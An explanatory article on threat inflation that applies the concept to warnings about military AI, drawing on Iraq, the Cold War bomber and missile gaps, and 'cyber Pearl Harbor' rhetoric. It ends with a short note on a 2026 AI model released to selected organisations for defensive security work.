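# Threat inflation and the framing of military AI risk

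## What is threat inflation, and how can it be recognised?

Threat inflation means creating concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". The wording comes from Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a volume of essays on American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Political scientists have mostly applied the term to alarm about enemy states, their weapons and terrorist groups. Critics now suspect threat inflation in warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) in war, such as claims that armed forces will hand killing over to machines, that the United States and China are in an AI arms race, or that the first country to build a vastly superior AI will dominate the rest.

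These warnings rely on a few technical terms. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision support system is software that gathers or sorts information or recommends actions, but leaves the decision to a person. A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions, writes and, when given tools, carries out tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks.

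### The parts of the definition

In their full definition, Thrall and Cramer call threat inflation an attempt by elites. In the cases they have in mind, these elites are mostly presidents and their officials. Fear can also spread through a population without elites encouraging it, which Rosenberg (2025) treats as a separate phenomenon in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*. For AI, the word "elites" has to be read slightly more broadly, since scientists, campaigners and company executives also raise alarms. The word "attempt" matters because many attempts fail, and why people exaggerate is a different question from why anyone believes them.

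Scope is the size of the harm and the number of people it would affect. Urgency is how soon it would come. A speaker can inflate one without the other, for instance by describing the scope of a real danger accurately but predicting it twenty years too early. The definition's weak point is its reliance on a disinterested analysis as the standard of comparison. Thrall and Cramer concede that several of their contributors find the definition imperfect, but they keep it as a baseline for comparing rival explanations.

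People can inflate a threat without lying. The political scientist Benjamin Friedman gives an example in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Someone warns skiers on New Hampshire's beginner slopes about avalanches by telling them about heli-skiers buried by snow in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true, but they give the skiers a false idea of the danger because the speaker doesn't say how likely an avalanche is on the beginner slopes.

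Rosenberg defines the term more narrowly, reserving "threat inflation" for people who knowingly exaggerate and using "threat emphasis" for those who sincerely think the danger is huge and appeal to fear to get something done. Rosenberg acknowledges that an outsider can rarely tell the two apart. Speakers only occasionally leave a record of their intent. In 1947 Senator Arthur Vandenberg purportedly advised President Truman to "scare the hell out of the American people" about communism, and in the 2000s Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his staff in a memo to "keep elevating the threat". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) faces the same difficulty with Americans who describe China as racing towards superintelligence, since some of them probably believe it and others may be inflating the threat on purpose.

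Because motives are hard to see, the wider definition is more useful, and the test is whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. Sincere alarm can also do harm. As Rosenberg recounts, once Truman had described communism as a global danger, his opponents used the same logic to demand more aid for the Chinese Nationalists. Truman approved the money in 1948, although he had compared such aid to pouring money down a rat hole. The later outcry over who had "lost" China weighed on President Johnson when he decided to stay in Vietnam.

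Honest error differs from threat inflation because an analyst who merely has poor information will overstate some dangers and understate others, and will revise the estimate when better information arrives. Precaution is harder to distinguish from inflation, because people whose job is to warn are supposed to think about bad outcomes. Lin (2012) writes that many intelligence analysts feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know the outer limit of the harm, though the worst case is rarely the most likely one. This is appropriate as long as the estimate is clearly identified as a worst case. It becomes inflation when someone further up the chain drops that qualification and presents the worst case as the forecast.

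For telling inflation from ordinary caution, Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers four marks, any one of which is enough:

1. The claims go beyond the range that disinterested experts would accept as plausible.
2. The speaker asserts the worst case on one factual issue after another, although the issues have little or no logical connection.
3. The speaker applies a double standard to evidence, and accepts alarming reports on weaker grounds than reassuring ones.
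4. The argument is circular.

Members of President George W. Bush's administration showed the fourth mark before the Iraq war, when they cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions. The second mark is perhaps the most useful in practice, because an observer can apply it without knowing the truth about any single issue. Honest mistakes about unrelated matters should not all point the same way.

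### Four families of explanation

Thrall and Cramer sort the theories of threat inflation by where in the process the inflation starts, according to each theory. Leaders first perceive a threat, then work out how to present it, then present it through the news media, and finally either succeed or fail in changing opinion and policy.

Realists, who explain foreign policy by the competition of states for security, argue that no government can be sure what another intends. A prudent government therefore prepares for the worst and may "spin" the danger a little to mobilise the public. On this view, much of what critics call inflation is a disagreement about worst cases that only hindsight has settled. Realists do not expect to eliminate the problem, but they think better intelligence can reduce the harm somewhat.

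Psychological theories explain threat inflation by how leaders process the information they receive. People interpret ambiguous facts to fit their expectations, and they hold on to beliefs after the evidence turns against them. They also tend to attribute other people's behaviour to character and their own to circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. A government that buys arms because it feels provoked can therefore take a rival's purchases as proof of hostility. Some of these biases are shortcuts in reasoning, while others protect the ego or justify past decisions. The latter help explain how leaders whose conduct looks self-serving can sincerely believe that they are acting for the nation.

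Domestic explanations focus on how threats are presented and on the political contest around them. Officials, agencies and politicians have electoral, bureaucratic or material reasons to promote a threat, and whether they succeed depends on Congress, lobbies and the press. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas and identities shape politics, return to perception but treat it as a product of history and culture. They ask why a society finds some enemies believable, and why one way of talking about danger replaces the others.

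Most scholars accept that several of these causes operate together, but which one they emphasise matters because each implies a different remedy. If leaders misperceive threats, the remedy is better analysis. If they mislead on purpose, better analysis will go unread, or officials will quote only the convenient parts. Friedman thinks his colleagues favour the first diagnosis too readily. In his view, it flatters the analysts who would supply the correction, threatens no powerful interest, and leaves out dishonesty.

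### Iraq and the marketplace of ideas

The American debate of 2002 and 2003 over invading Iraq brought the term "threat inflation" into common use. Kaufmann set out to explain why the "marketplace of ideas" failed in that debate. Many scholars had believed that this marketplace protects democracies well against inflated threats. In their theory, voters bear the burden of war and so have reason to scrutinise the arguments for it, while a free press, independent experts and an opposition party expose the bad arguments.

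The Bush administration made four main arguments for invading Iraq: deterrence would not work on Saddam Hussein, he was cooperating with al-Qaeda, he was close to getting nuclear weapons, and he already had chemical and biological ones. Almost none of this held up, and Kaufmann argues that nearly all of it could have been refuted before the war with information available inside and outside the government. None of the more than 30 senators and 100 representatives who attended hearings between July and October 2002 questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or a nuclear threat. Public support for an invasion rose from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003. A year after the invasion, when searches had found none of these weapons, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed them.

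Kaufmann names five causes, including the White House's control over the release of intelligence. Before Congress voted in October 2002, the White House published part of an official estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents. The president also has an authority on foreign affairs that critics lack, however good their evidence. The press, the experts and the opposition did not do the job the theory assigns them, and the attacks of 11 September had created an atmosphere of crisis.

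The remaining cause is how the administration posed the question. For a decade the question had been whether the United States could contain Iraq's aggression against its neighbours, and most experts and politicians had decided that it could. Changing their minds would have been slow, so the administration raised a second question, whether Hussein would attack Americans directly. Few people had firm opinions on this, and doubters risked looking soft. Many who had favoured containment ended up on the other side once the second question became the main one. Kaufmann draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that with three or more options and more than one value at stake, no voting rule can reliably turn individual preferences into a single will of the majority. Whoever chooses which value the debate is about can therefore change the result without changing anybody's mind on the old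 question.

*Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005) is a debate over how much each of these causes mattered. Ronald Krebs attributed nearly everything to 11 September. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, and strong fear makes them focus on what is possible rather than what is probable. After the attacks, opponents of the war could still say that an Iraqi strike on America was improbable, but the argument no longer won support. Most Democrats who might have led the opposition kept quiet, though they had not been persuaded. Krebs calls this rhetorical coercion, in which one side leaves the other with no reply that an audience will accept.

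Political scientist Daniel Nexon, discussing the exchange in Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), thought Krebs's central argument held up fairly well but risked circularity, because the fact that no opposition succeeded does not prove that none could have. Better organised opponents might have found arguments that scholars looking back cannot imagine. Kaufmann expects that similar failures may recur, since four of his five causes are permanent features of American politics. If Krebs is right, however, inflated claims should mostly fail without a catastrophe behind them. A single case cannot decide between the two accounts, as Kaufmann admits when he declines to predict the future from it. Friedman's observation that alarmism is common in American policy debate but rarely works gives Krebs some support.

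### Who gains from alarm

Friedman's own explanation starts from how costs and benefits are distributed. Suppose a weapons programme costs each of 100 million taxpayers ten dollars and brings a billion dollars to one company and the towns where it builds. No taxpayer will spend a week studying missiles to save ten dollars, but the company and the towns will study the subject closely, hire experts, and tell everyone else why the programme is necessary. Information about foreign threats is also unusually expensive to gather, and governments keep much of it secret, so the public depends on people with a stake in the answer. Friedman concludes that people tend to inflate threats to justify policies that benefit a few and spread the costs across many.

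Threat inflation can arise from institutional and career incentives, without any conspiracy. Military services defend the missions they have built careers and hierarchies around. Members of Congress defend local bases. Defence analysts who hope for a government post learn that warning about foreign dangers is safer than warning about overreaction. Journalists rely on official sources. Companies and agencies with a stake in military AI face similar incentives.

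Few people earn a living by calming others' fears. A nation that avoids exaggerating a threat gains only what NDU Press (2016), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, calls a "quiet success", which brings no headlines. Rosenberg notes that politicians usually suffer more for seeming to underrate a danger than for overrating it, though not always. In 2012, for example, Mitt Romney called Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States. President Obama, his opponent, mocked him for it, and the remark hurt Romney politically.

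Friedman's theory also predicts that some real threats will be neglected, which sceptics about AI warnings tend to overlook. He expects little response to a threat, even a real one, when the remedy would impose heavy costs on a few people and spread its benefits thinly. When both costs and benefits fall on organised groups, he expects a more balanced debate because each side checks the other. A company that sells smoke alarms may be right about the risk of fire, so an interest in a warning is a reason to examine it but not evidence that it is false.

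### Framing and securitisation

Writers can cause alarm without overstating any fact, through their choice of which facts to mention. Framing means selecting some features of a problem over others, which suggests a cause and a remedy. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, lists four things a frame can do: define the problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a treatment. His example is American news coverage during the Cold War. Reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, described the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and presented American support for the other side as the solution.

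The best-known evidence that wording alone can change a decision is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman describes. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people given this choice, 72% took the certain option. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% took the certain option when it meant that 400 people would die. Both descriptions are accurate. Nobody can describe a danger without selecting what to mention, so not every frame is inflation, but the selection becomes a fault when it hides something that would change the decision.

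Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars, developed the idea from the late 1980s. In their account, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone presents it as one and the audience accepts this. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, point out how loosely the founders described that acceptance. There may be several audiences who disagree. In 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over the public on Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, which was the consent he needed to act.

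At the Paris AI summit in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contends that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, choices that have several legitimate answers become yes-or-no questions of national survival, and arguments for regulation stand little chance. This claim about the effect of the language could be correct even if the foreign danger were as large as Vance suggested. Securitisation theorists study how a community comes to treat something as a threat, whatever its objective features, so a finding of securitisation does not settle whether anyone has exaggerated.

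### Is there a neutral yardstick?

If threat inflation means going beyond what a disinterested analysis would justify, someone has to produce that analysis. The obvious objection is that everyone who studies threats has a position that could influence their judgment. In *Assessing Threats*, Thielmann (2016) looks back on a career in the executive and legislative branches of the US government and applies to threat assessment the old saying that where you stand depends on where you sit. Realists add that it is usually impossible to know at the time which estimates lie outside the plausible range.

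Hindsight makes the problem worse. A Cato Institute essay on threat assessment asserts that every threat Americans have accepted as significant in recent decades was then "unwisely inflated". A claim that sweeping is itself suspect. A danger that precautions averted leaves much the same record as one that never existed, since in both cases nothing happened. People also underestimate threats. *The Dangers of Alarmism*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), judges Cold War alarm excessive, yet traces part of it to the experience of the 1930s and early 1940s, when Americans had underestimated Japan's capacity and its willingness to take risks. Romney's remark about Russia has seemed less exaggerated since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

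No neutral analyst exists, and a warning is not necessarily inflated because the harm never came. Readers can still assess a warning by breaking it into separate estimates and checking each against what people could have known at the time. The main questions are how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how soon it would come, and whether the proposed remedy would reduce it.

Suppose a harm would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a remedy that uses 10 units would prevent a fifth of that loss. If the harm is certain, the remedy saves 200 units. If the harm has probability p, the remedy saves 200 × p units on average. The remedy is therefore worth adopting when 200 × p is greater than 10, or when p exceeds 5%.

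So a government that puts the danger at 6% should buy the remedy, even though it believes that the harm will probably never happen. It will also look foolish 94 times out of 100. This is why a count of false alarms cannot by itself convict those who raised them, and why "it is unlikely" is an incomplete answer to a warning. The break-even probability moves a good deal when the other estimates change:

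| What changes | Probability above which acting pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing: harm 1,000, remedy costs 10 and prevents a fifth | 5% |
| The harm would cost 10,000 | 0.5% |
| The remedy prevents only a fiftieth of the harm | 50% |
| The remedy has side effects that raise its full cost to 40 | 20% |
| The harm lies 20 years off, with future costs discounted at 3% a year | about 9% |

The third row deserves the most attention. Suppose everyone agrees that the harm has a 10% chance of happening, and the remedy costs 10. If the remedy prevents a fifth of the harm, it saves 20 on average, but if it prevents only a fiftieth, it saves 2. The danger is the same in both cases, so a speaker who describes it accurately can still badly mislead the public by overstating what the remedy will do. Timing also matters for reasons besides discounting. A government can wait and learn if the harm is distant and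 the remedy is quick to put in place, but not if the remedy takes as long to build as the threat takes to arrive.

The case of Iraq shows that the questions can be applied fairly, without relying on hindsight. On likelihood, an intelligence estimate of October 2002 had concluded that Hussein was unlikely to start an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction. No one disputed how severe such an attack would be. On timing, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that leaving Hussein with his weapons for a few more months or years was "not an option", while the State Department's own intelligence bureau had declined to give any timeline for a nuclear programme that it did not see happening. On the remedy, officials promised a short and cheap occupation, and Kaufmann finds that almost no one challenged this before the war. The bureau's dissent stayed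 secret until July 2003, so it can be held against the officials who had read it, but hardly against voters.

The test is less helpful when the supposed harm is enormous. As severity rises, the break-even probability falls towards zero, so a speaker who invokes the end of civilisation can seem to justify almost any expense, however unlikely the harm. Because severity is then easy to exaggerate and hard to check, the proposed remedy needs the most scrutiny, including of the chance that it makes matters worse. Governments know this problem as the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that even if China is not racing towards superintelligence now, it could feel compelled to start if enough Americans insist that it is.

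## How accurate were earlier warnings about new military technology?

Governments have declassified many of their old forecasts, so historians can compare them with what happened. The best-documented cases are American. In the 1950s, US intelligence analysts forecast hundreds of Soviet bombers and then hundreds of Soviet missiles, which never appeared or appeared years later. From 1991 onwards, American officials warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would cripple the country. Both sets of warnings went well beyond the evidence. But American intelligence also missed real dangers during the Cold War, and by 2026 AI had made some of the old cyber warnings more plausible.

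### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s many American officials believed in a "bomber gap", meaning that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range jet bombers. They worried mainly about a four-engined jet that the Americans named the Bison. In April 1954 American air attachés, the officers who report on foreign air forces from an embassy, saw at least twelve Bisons, perhaps twenty, at a rehearsal for Moscow's May Day air show. At another display, on 13 July 1955, they counted formations of ten, nine and nine. Air Force intelligence reasoned that a country able to put 28 bombers in the air at once must have built about twice that number.

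*The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history, suggests that the Soviets may have cheated at the air show by having the same ten aircraft circle the reviewing stand in different formations. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account appears in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, writes that nobody has confirmed the trick. In any case, the show mainly seemed to confirm a forecast that analysts were building by other means.

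The analysts started from the floor space of the Fili aircraft plant in Moscow, which they measured on aerial photographs the Germans had taken during the Second World War. They worked out how many bombers a factory of that size could make if it used the space efficiently. They borrowed the "learning curve", the rate at which production speeds up as workers gain experience, from American manufacturers. They assumed that the plant ran two shifts and that the Soviets would open a second plant once the first reached its peak. From this they estimated that the Soviets would have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s.

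Each step was defensible, but they all assumed that the Soviets were building as fast as they could. Analysts believed this because they thought Moscow's main aim was to be able to strike a long list of American targets, which US studies had concluded would take about 500 bombers. The estimate of what the Soviets could build therefore matched the estimate of what they needed. Kaplan writes that analysts then treated any evidence that fitted the supposed aim as true, regardless of evidence to the contrary.

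The official forecast appeared in March 1956 in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies. The agencies believed the Soviets had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears (propeller-driven heavy bombers) and expected them to have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. They admitted they could not estimate the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us", and had relied partly on judgments about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. According to the CIA history, the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in total and kept about 100 Bears in service with their long-range bomber force.

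Economists made the first serious challenge to the official estimate of Soviet bomber production. In the 1950s the armed services did most of the military analysis, but a CIA group under Edward Proctor estimated Soviet defence spending, and its members knew how to read factory markings. They noticed that the tail numbers on photographed Bison bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each plane was made. The gap between numbers 22 and 24 was about as long as the gap between 24 and 31, which left no time to build planes 25 to 29. The Air Force had assumed that the plant made bombers in batches of ten, but Proctor's group concluded that the batches contained five, so production was about half the official figure.

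The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh all the other evidence. If each batch had contained ten planes, a plane photographed at random would have had an even chance of carrying a number from the upper half. The chance that fifteen such planes would all have numbers from the lower half is less than 1 in 30,000. The Air Force could still have been right if something had kept the upper half of each batch from being photographed, but it would have needed evidence for that.

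Aerial photographs supported the economists. In July 1956 the U-2, a new American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons at any of them. According to *Metz, France*, a page on a museum's website, this evidence allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52 bombers. The public argument continued because the flights were secret. Official forecasts came down slowly. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, a member of the White House staff, compares the annual estimates. In 1957 the agencies acknowledged that Soviet bomber production had fallen short of their forecast, and in 1958 they concluded that the Soviets had probably given up on a rapid build-up.

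### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

By then the argument had moved to missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. These were real achievements, and no defence existed against such a missile in flight. In November US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 intercontinental missiles of its own, called Atlas, by 1961.

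Kaplan traces the figure of 500 missiles to the discredited bomber forecast. Analysts no longer expected the bombers but still believed that Moscow wanted a force of that size quickly, so Air Force intelligence in effect replaced bombers with missiles in the forecast. Proctor's economists did not object, because they had doubted the production figures but never the Soviet aims.

In the same month a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer and former head of the Ford Foundation, delivered a secret report to President Eisenhower. Eisenhower had asked for advice on shelters against nuclear attack, but the panel proposed a much larger military, with spending up by half. It relied on Air Force intelligence that predicted the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles, or even a thousand. Eisenhower set most of the advice aside, but someone leaked the conclusions to the press, and "missile gap" became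 a common charge against him.

By August 1958 American radar and other sensors had detected only six Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, knew from his company's experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. The Soviets therefore could not be close to deploying the hundreds of missiles in the forecast. Lanphier saw the contradiction but decided that the CIA must have missed some tests. Investigators found no missed tests, and their best guess was that his sources had mistakenly counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Over the following months the CIA's leaders slowly accepted that the forecast itself was wrong.

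In February 1960 the agencies lowered their figures and began counting launchers, because a missile without a launcher is not an immediate threat. The Air Force dissented, and did so again in later estimates. The table compares these forecasts with the actual numbers, which the CIA established afterwards by analysing the whole Soviet programme. The figures for September 1961 come from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), and the rest from Bird and Bird.

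| Forecast of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (in September) | no figure | 75–125 |
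| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| True number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

In February 1960, most members of the intelligence board expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. The Soviets turned out to have four. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the declassified text of that forecast, every member thought more than 200 launchers unlikely, but none allowed for a number close to four. Because analysts had not identified any launch sites outside the test range, their forecast should have included numbers close to zero.

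For mid-1963 the same forecast was only four or five times too high, and a build-up did come. A later estimate in the State Department's published records projects 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964 and 250 to 350 for mid-1965. The majority had expected 250 to 350 for mid-1962, so by this measure they were about three years early.

Warnings about Soviet missiles exaggerated urgency more than scope, the two terms used in the definition of threat inflation, but the whole alarm was about urgency. Critics of Eisenhower feared a period around 1960 and 1961 in which Soviet missiles could destroy America's bombers on the ground, before the United States had enough missiles in protected silos and submarines to strike back. The United States would have these by 1963, so a Soviet force that arrived three years late was a much smaller danger.

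American analysts wrongly took continued tests of the first Soviet missile as a sign of wide deployment. In about 1958, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller design. The missile flew well, but it was huge, needed massive launch facilities, and used a very cold liquid fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. The analysts were broadly right about a less discussed danger, Soviet medium-range missiles. In September 1961 they counted 250 to 300 operational launchers for these, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

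### How analysts interpreted the missing launch sites

In the spring of 1960 an American working group reviewed about 95 places where the Soviets might have based intercontinental missiles. It confirmed one, the test range, and rated four others as possible and none as probable. Proctor and his deputy, Roland Inlow, asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles on a large scale. They calculated that the Soviets would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories to deploy 500 missiles, and activity on that scale should have left traces.

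U-2s had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so the absence of traces did not prove that there were no missiles. Bird and Bird describe the task as proving a negative, which required full coverage of all the likely sites. After Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, Eisenhower stopped the flights, and the agencies disagreed more than ever in the August 1960 estimate. The CIA expected 400 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

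When searches found no evidence of the predicted Soviet missiles, the Air Force said the searchers were missing something. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, went further. One of them, George Keegan, gave briefings with charts and photographs that supposedly showed missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. By that reasoning, no search could count against the forecast, because finding nothing only meant that the Soviets had hidden the missiles well.

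In September 1961 the Air Force's intelligence chief still maintained that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. He reasonably pointed out that the first missile had performed well for more than 18 months and that the Soviets were still testing it. But he also argued that their "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Kaufmann found the same circular reasoning in the case for invading Iraq.

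Careful outsiders were also misled. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working mostly for the Air Force, tested their conclusions by varying the assumptions. They had seen a forecast of 500 missiles, so they thought 150 or 250 were generously low figures to try. They received their intelligence from the Air Force and did not know that other agencies expected as few as 50. RAND's Albert Wohlstetter argued in an influential article of January 1959 that American bombers might not survive a surprise attack. Kaplan shows that this argument relied on the same inflated forecasts, although Wohlstetter said that the comparison of missile numbers was beside the point.

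New evidence ended the belief. In August 1960 the first successful flight of Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 missions together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing and that hardly any missiles were operational, though he warned that the Soviets would eventually have many. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was probably still too high. But their forecast of 75 to 125 for 1963 was right, as the true number was 91.

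### Who gained, and what the alarm paid for

Friedman's argument that organised interests drive threat inflation fits this episode well. A large Soviet bomber or missile force justified a large American one, which meant money and prestige for the Air Force. Lanphier's company stood to win orders. Lanphier took his story to Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who wanted to run for president. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 campaign and continued to use it after military and CIA officials briefed him in July, although historians disagree about what he believed.

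The lowest forecasts also came from interested parties. The Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force would have weakened the case for thousands of American missiles. Colleagues in the CIA and the Air Force dismissed the Army and Navy figures partly for that reason, but those figures turned out to be the closest to the truth. Anyone who judged the forecasts by motive would have had to reject all of the services' figures, including the best ones.

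Soviet leaders encouraged the alarm. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and CIA analysts accepted the statement as fact. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis but blames Soviet missile tests and space flights, which impressed everyone from analysts to the public. The agency had a reputation to protect, but without Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts, the same estimates would probably have frightened fewer people.

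In 2002 the White House published alarming intelligence about Iraq and withheld the doubts, whereas in the missile gap debate of 1960 the president doubted the alarming forecasts but kept the reassuring evidence secret. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had become of the earlier bomber gap, learned how those forecasts had failed, and distrusted the new ones. But he would not reveal the U-2 flights. When Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, presented lower figures to the Senate in January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the agency had switched from estimating what the Soviets could build to estimating what they probably would build. The new method was an improvement, but it looked like manipulation to senators who did not know about the U-2 photographs.

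Some of the resulting spending was clearly excessive. In 1967, President Johnson told an audience that satellites had shown American guesses to be "way off" and that the country had built things it did not need. Bird and Bird record that Soviet successes in 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The same shock brought new aid for students and support for science. Political pressure over the supposed missile gap also led the government to develop the spy planes and satellites that disproved it. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the United States was ahead in intercontinental missiles. Nobody can say exactly how many weapons it built because of the false forecasts, since it would have built many of them anyway.

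### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

Unlike warnings about missiles, warnings about computer attacks could not be based on a count of launchers. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Brito and Watkins argued that American debate about these attacks repeated the mistakes of the bomber gap and of Iraq. They accepted that criminals and hostile states posed real risks to networks, but objected that the public had no evidence it could check for the catastrophes officials described. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that usually favours lighter regulation, and the proposals they criticised would have regulated the internet, but their argument does not depend on that preference.

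One report that Brito and Watkins criticize was published in December 2008 by a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The commission described cybersecurity as a battle the United States was losing and called for regulation. It cited cases of espionage and mentioned that outsiders probed the Defense Department's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compare a probe, which even an unskilled hacker can carry out, to trying a doorknob to see whether the door is locked. The number of probes does not measure successful attacks, and stolen government files are little evidence that anyone could shut down the electricity grid.

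Their other main target was *Cyber War* (2010), a bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, and Robert Knake. Clarke and Knake described an attack that would take fifteen minutes and leave refineries burning, trains derailed, aircraft colliding, chemical plants releasing clouds of chlorine gas, and several thousand Americans dead. Most of their checkable evidence concerned denial-of-service attacks, a much milder method that they themselves called primitive. In such an attack, someone uses thousands of hijacked computers to send a website more requests than it can answer, and the site stops working until its operators filter out the traffic. Attackers did this to sites in Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008, and the United States and South Korea in July 2009.

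They also offered examples of damage to power grids that investigations contradicted. They suggested that a computer worm had contributed to the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America, but a joint American and Canadian investigation had ruled out malicious software. They attributed a 2007 blackout in Brazil to hackers, but the power company, the grid operator and the regulator each investigated and blamed soot and dust on the insulators.

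Clarke and Knake wrote that nobody had seen anything worse because the Russians were probably saving their best cyber weapons for a war with NATO. States do hide such weapons, so this may have been true. But the claim treated a lack of evidence as a reason for concern, as Keegan's claim about missiles in monasteries had, and nobody outside the secret services could test it. Newspapers seldom tried to test such claims. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its front page that foreign hackers had penetrated the American power grid, and its only sources were unnamed intelligence officials.

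Brito and Watkins did accept one case, Stuxnet, as the kind of evidence the debate needed. This hostile program, which researchers discovered in June 2010, took control of industrial equipment and damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Experts could examine the code and see how it worked. The case showed that a cyber attack could destroy machinery, but not how likely anyone was to use such a weapon against trains or power grids, or whether the proposed regulation would stop an attack like that.

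A reply on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy granted that the rhetoric was poor but argued that the danger was real. That argument gained some support in December 2015, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. But engineers restored power within hours, whereas Clarke and Knake had imagined cities running out of food.

In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, the fullest account of the phrase, Lawson and Middleton use rhetorical and content analysis to trace its use from 1991 to 2016. They find that its meaning barely changed in those 25 years. It nearly always referred to a sudden attack with catastrophic physical effects, usually on essential services such as power. Government officials did the most to spread it, often without evidence and without saying clearly who might attack, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically.

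In 2016 Russia attacked the United States through computer networks, but without causing the explosions or blackouts that earlier warnings had described. Its agents stole and published emails from Democratic politicians and spread propaganda on social media to influence the presidential election. According to Lawson and Middleton, many critics have since argued that the fixation on catastrophe had drawn the country's attention away from this kind of attack.

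Officials had warned mostly about a different kind of attack. Whether the warnings made the country less ready is harder to establish, because the government hesitated in 2016 for other reasons too, including President Obama's fear of seeming to interfere in the election himself. Critics would need to show that officials had turned down work on propaganda and leaks because they were preparing for blackouts. Even without that proof, the case illustrates a problem with framing that a count of false alarms would not capture. A vivid picture of one kind of attack can draw attention away from another, even when the danger it depicts is real and the preparations are sensible.

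### The old scepticism in 2026

AI has changed part of this argument. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of what the company described as a leap in its hacking ability. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let these organisations find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools.

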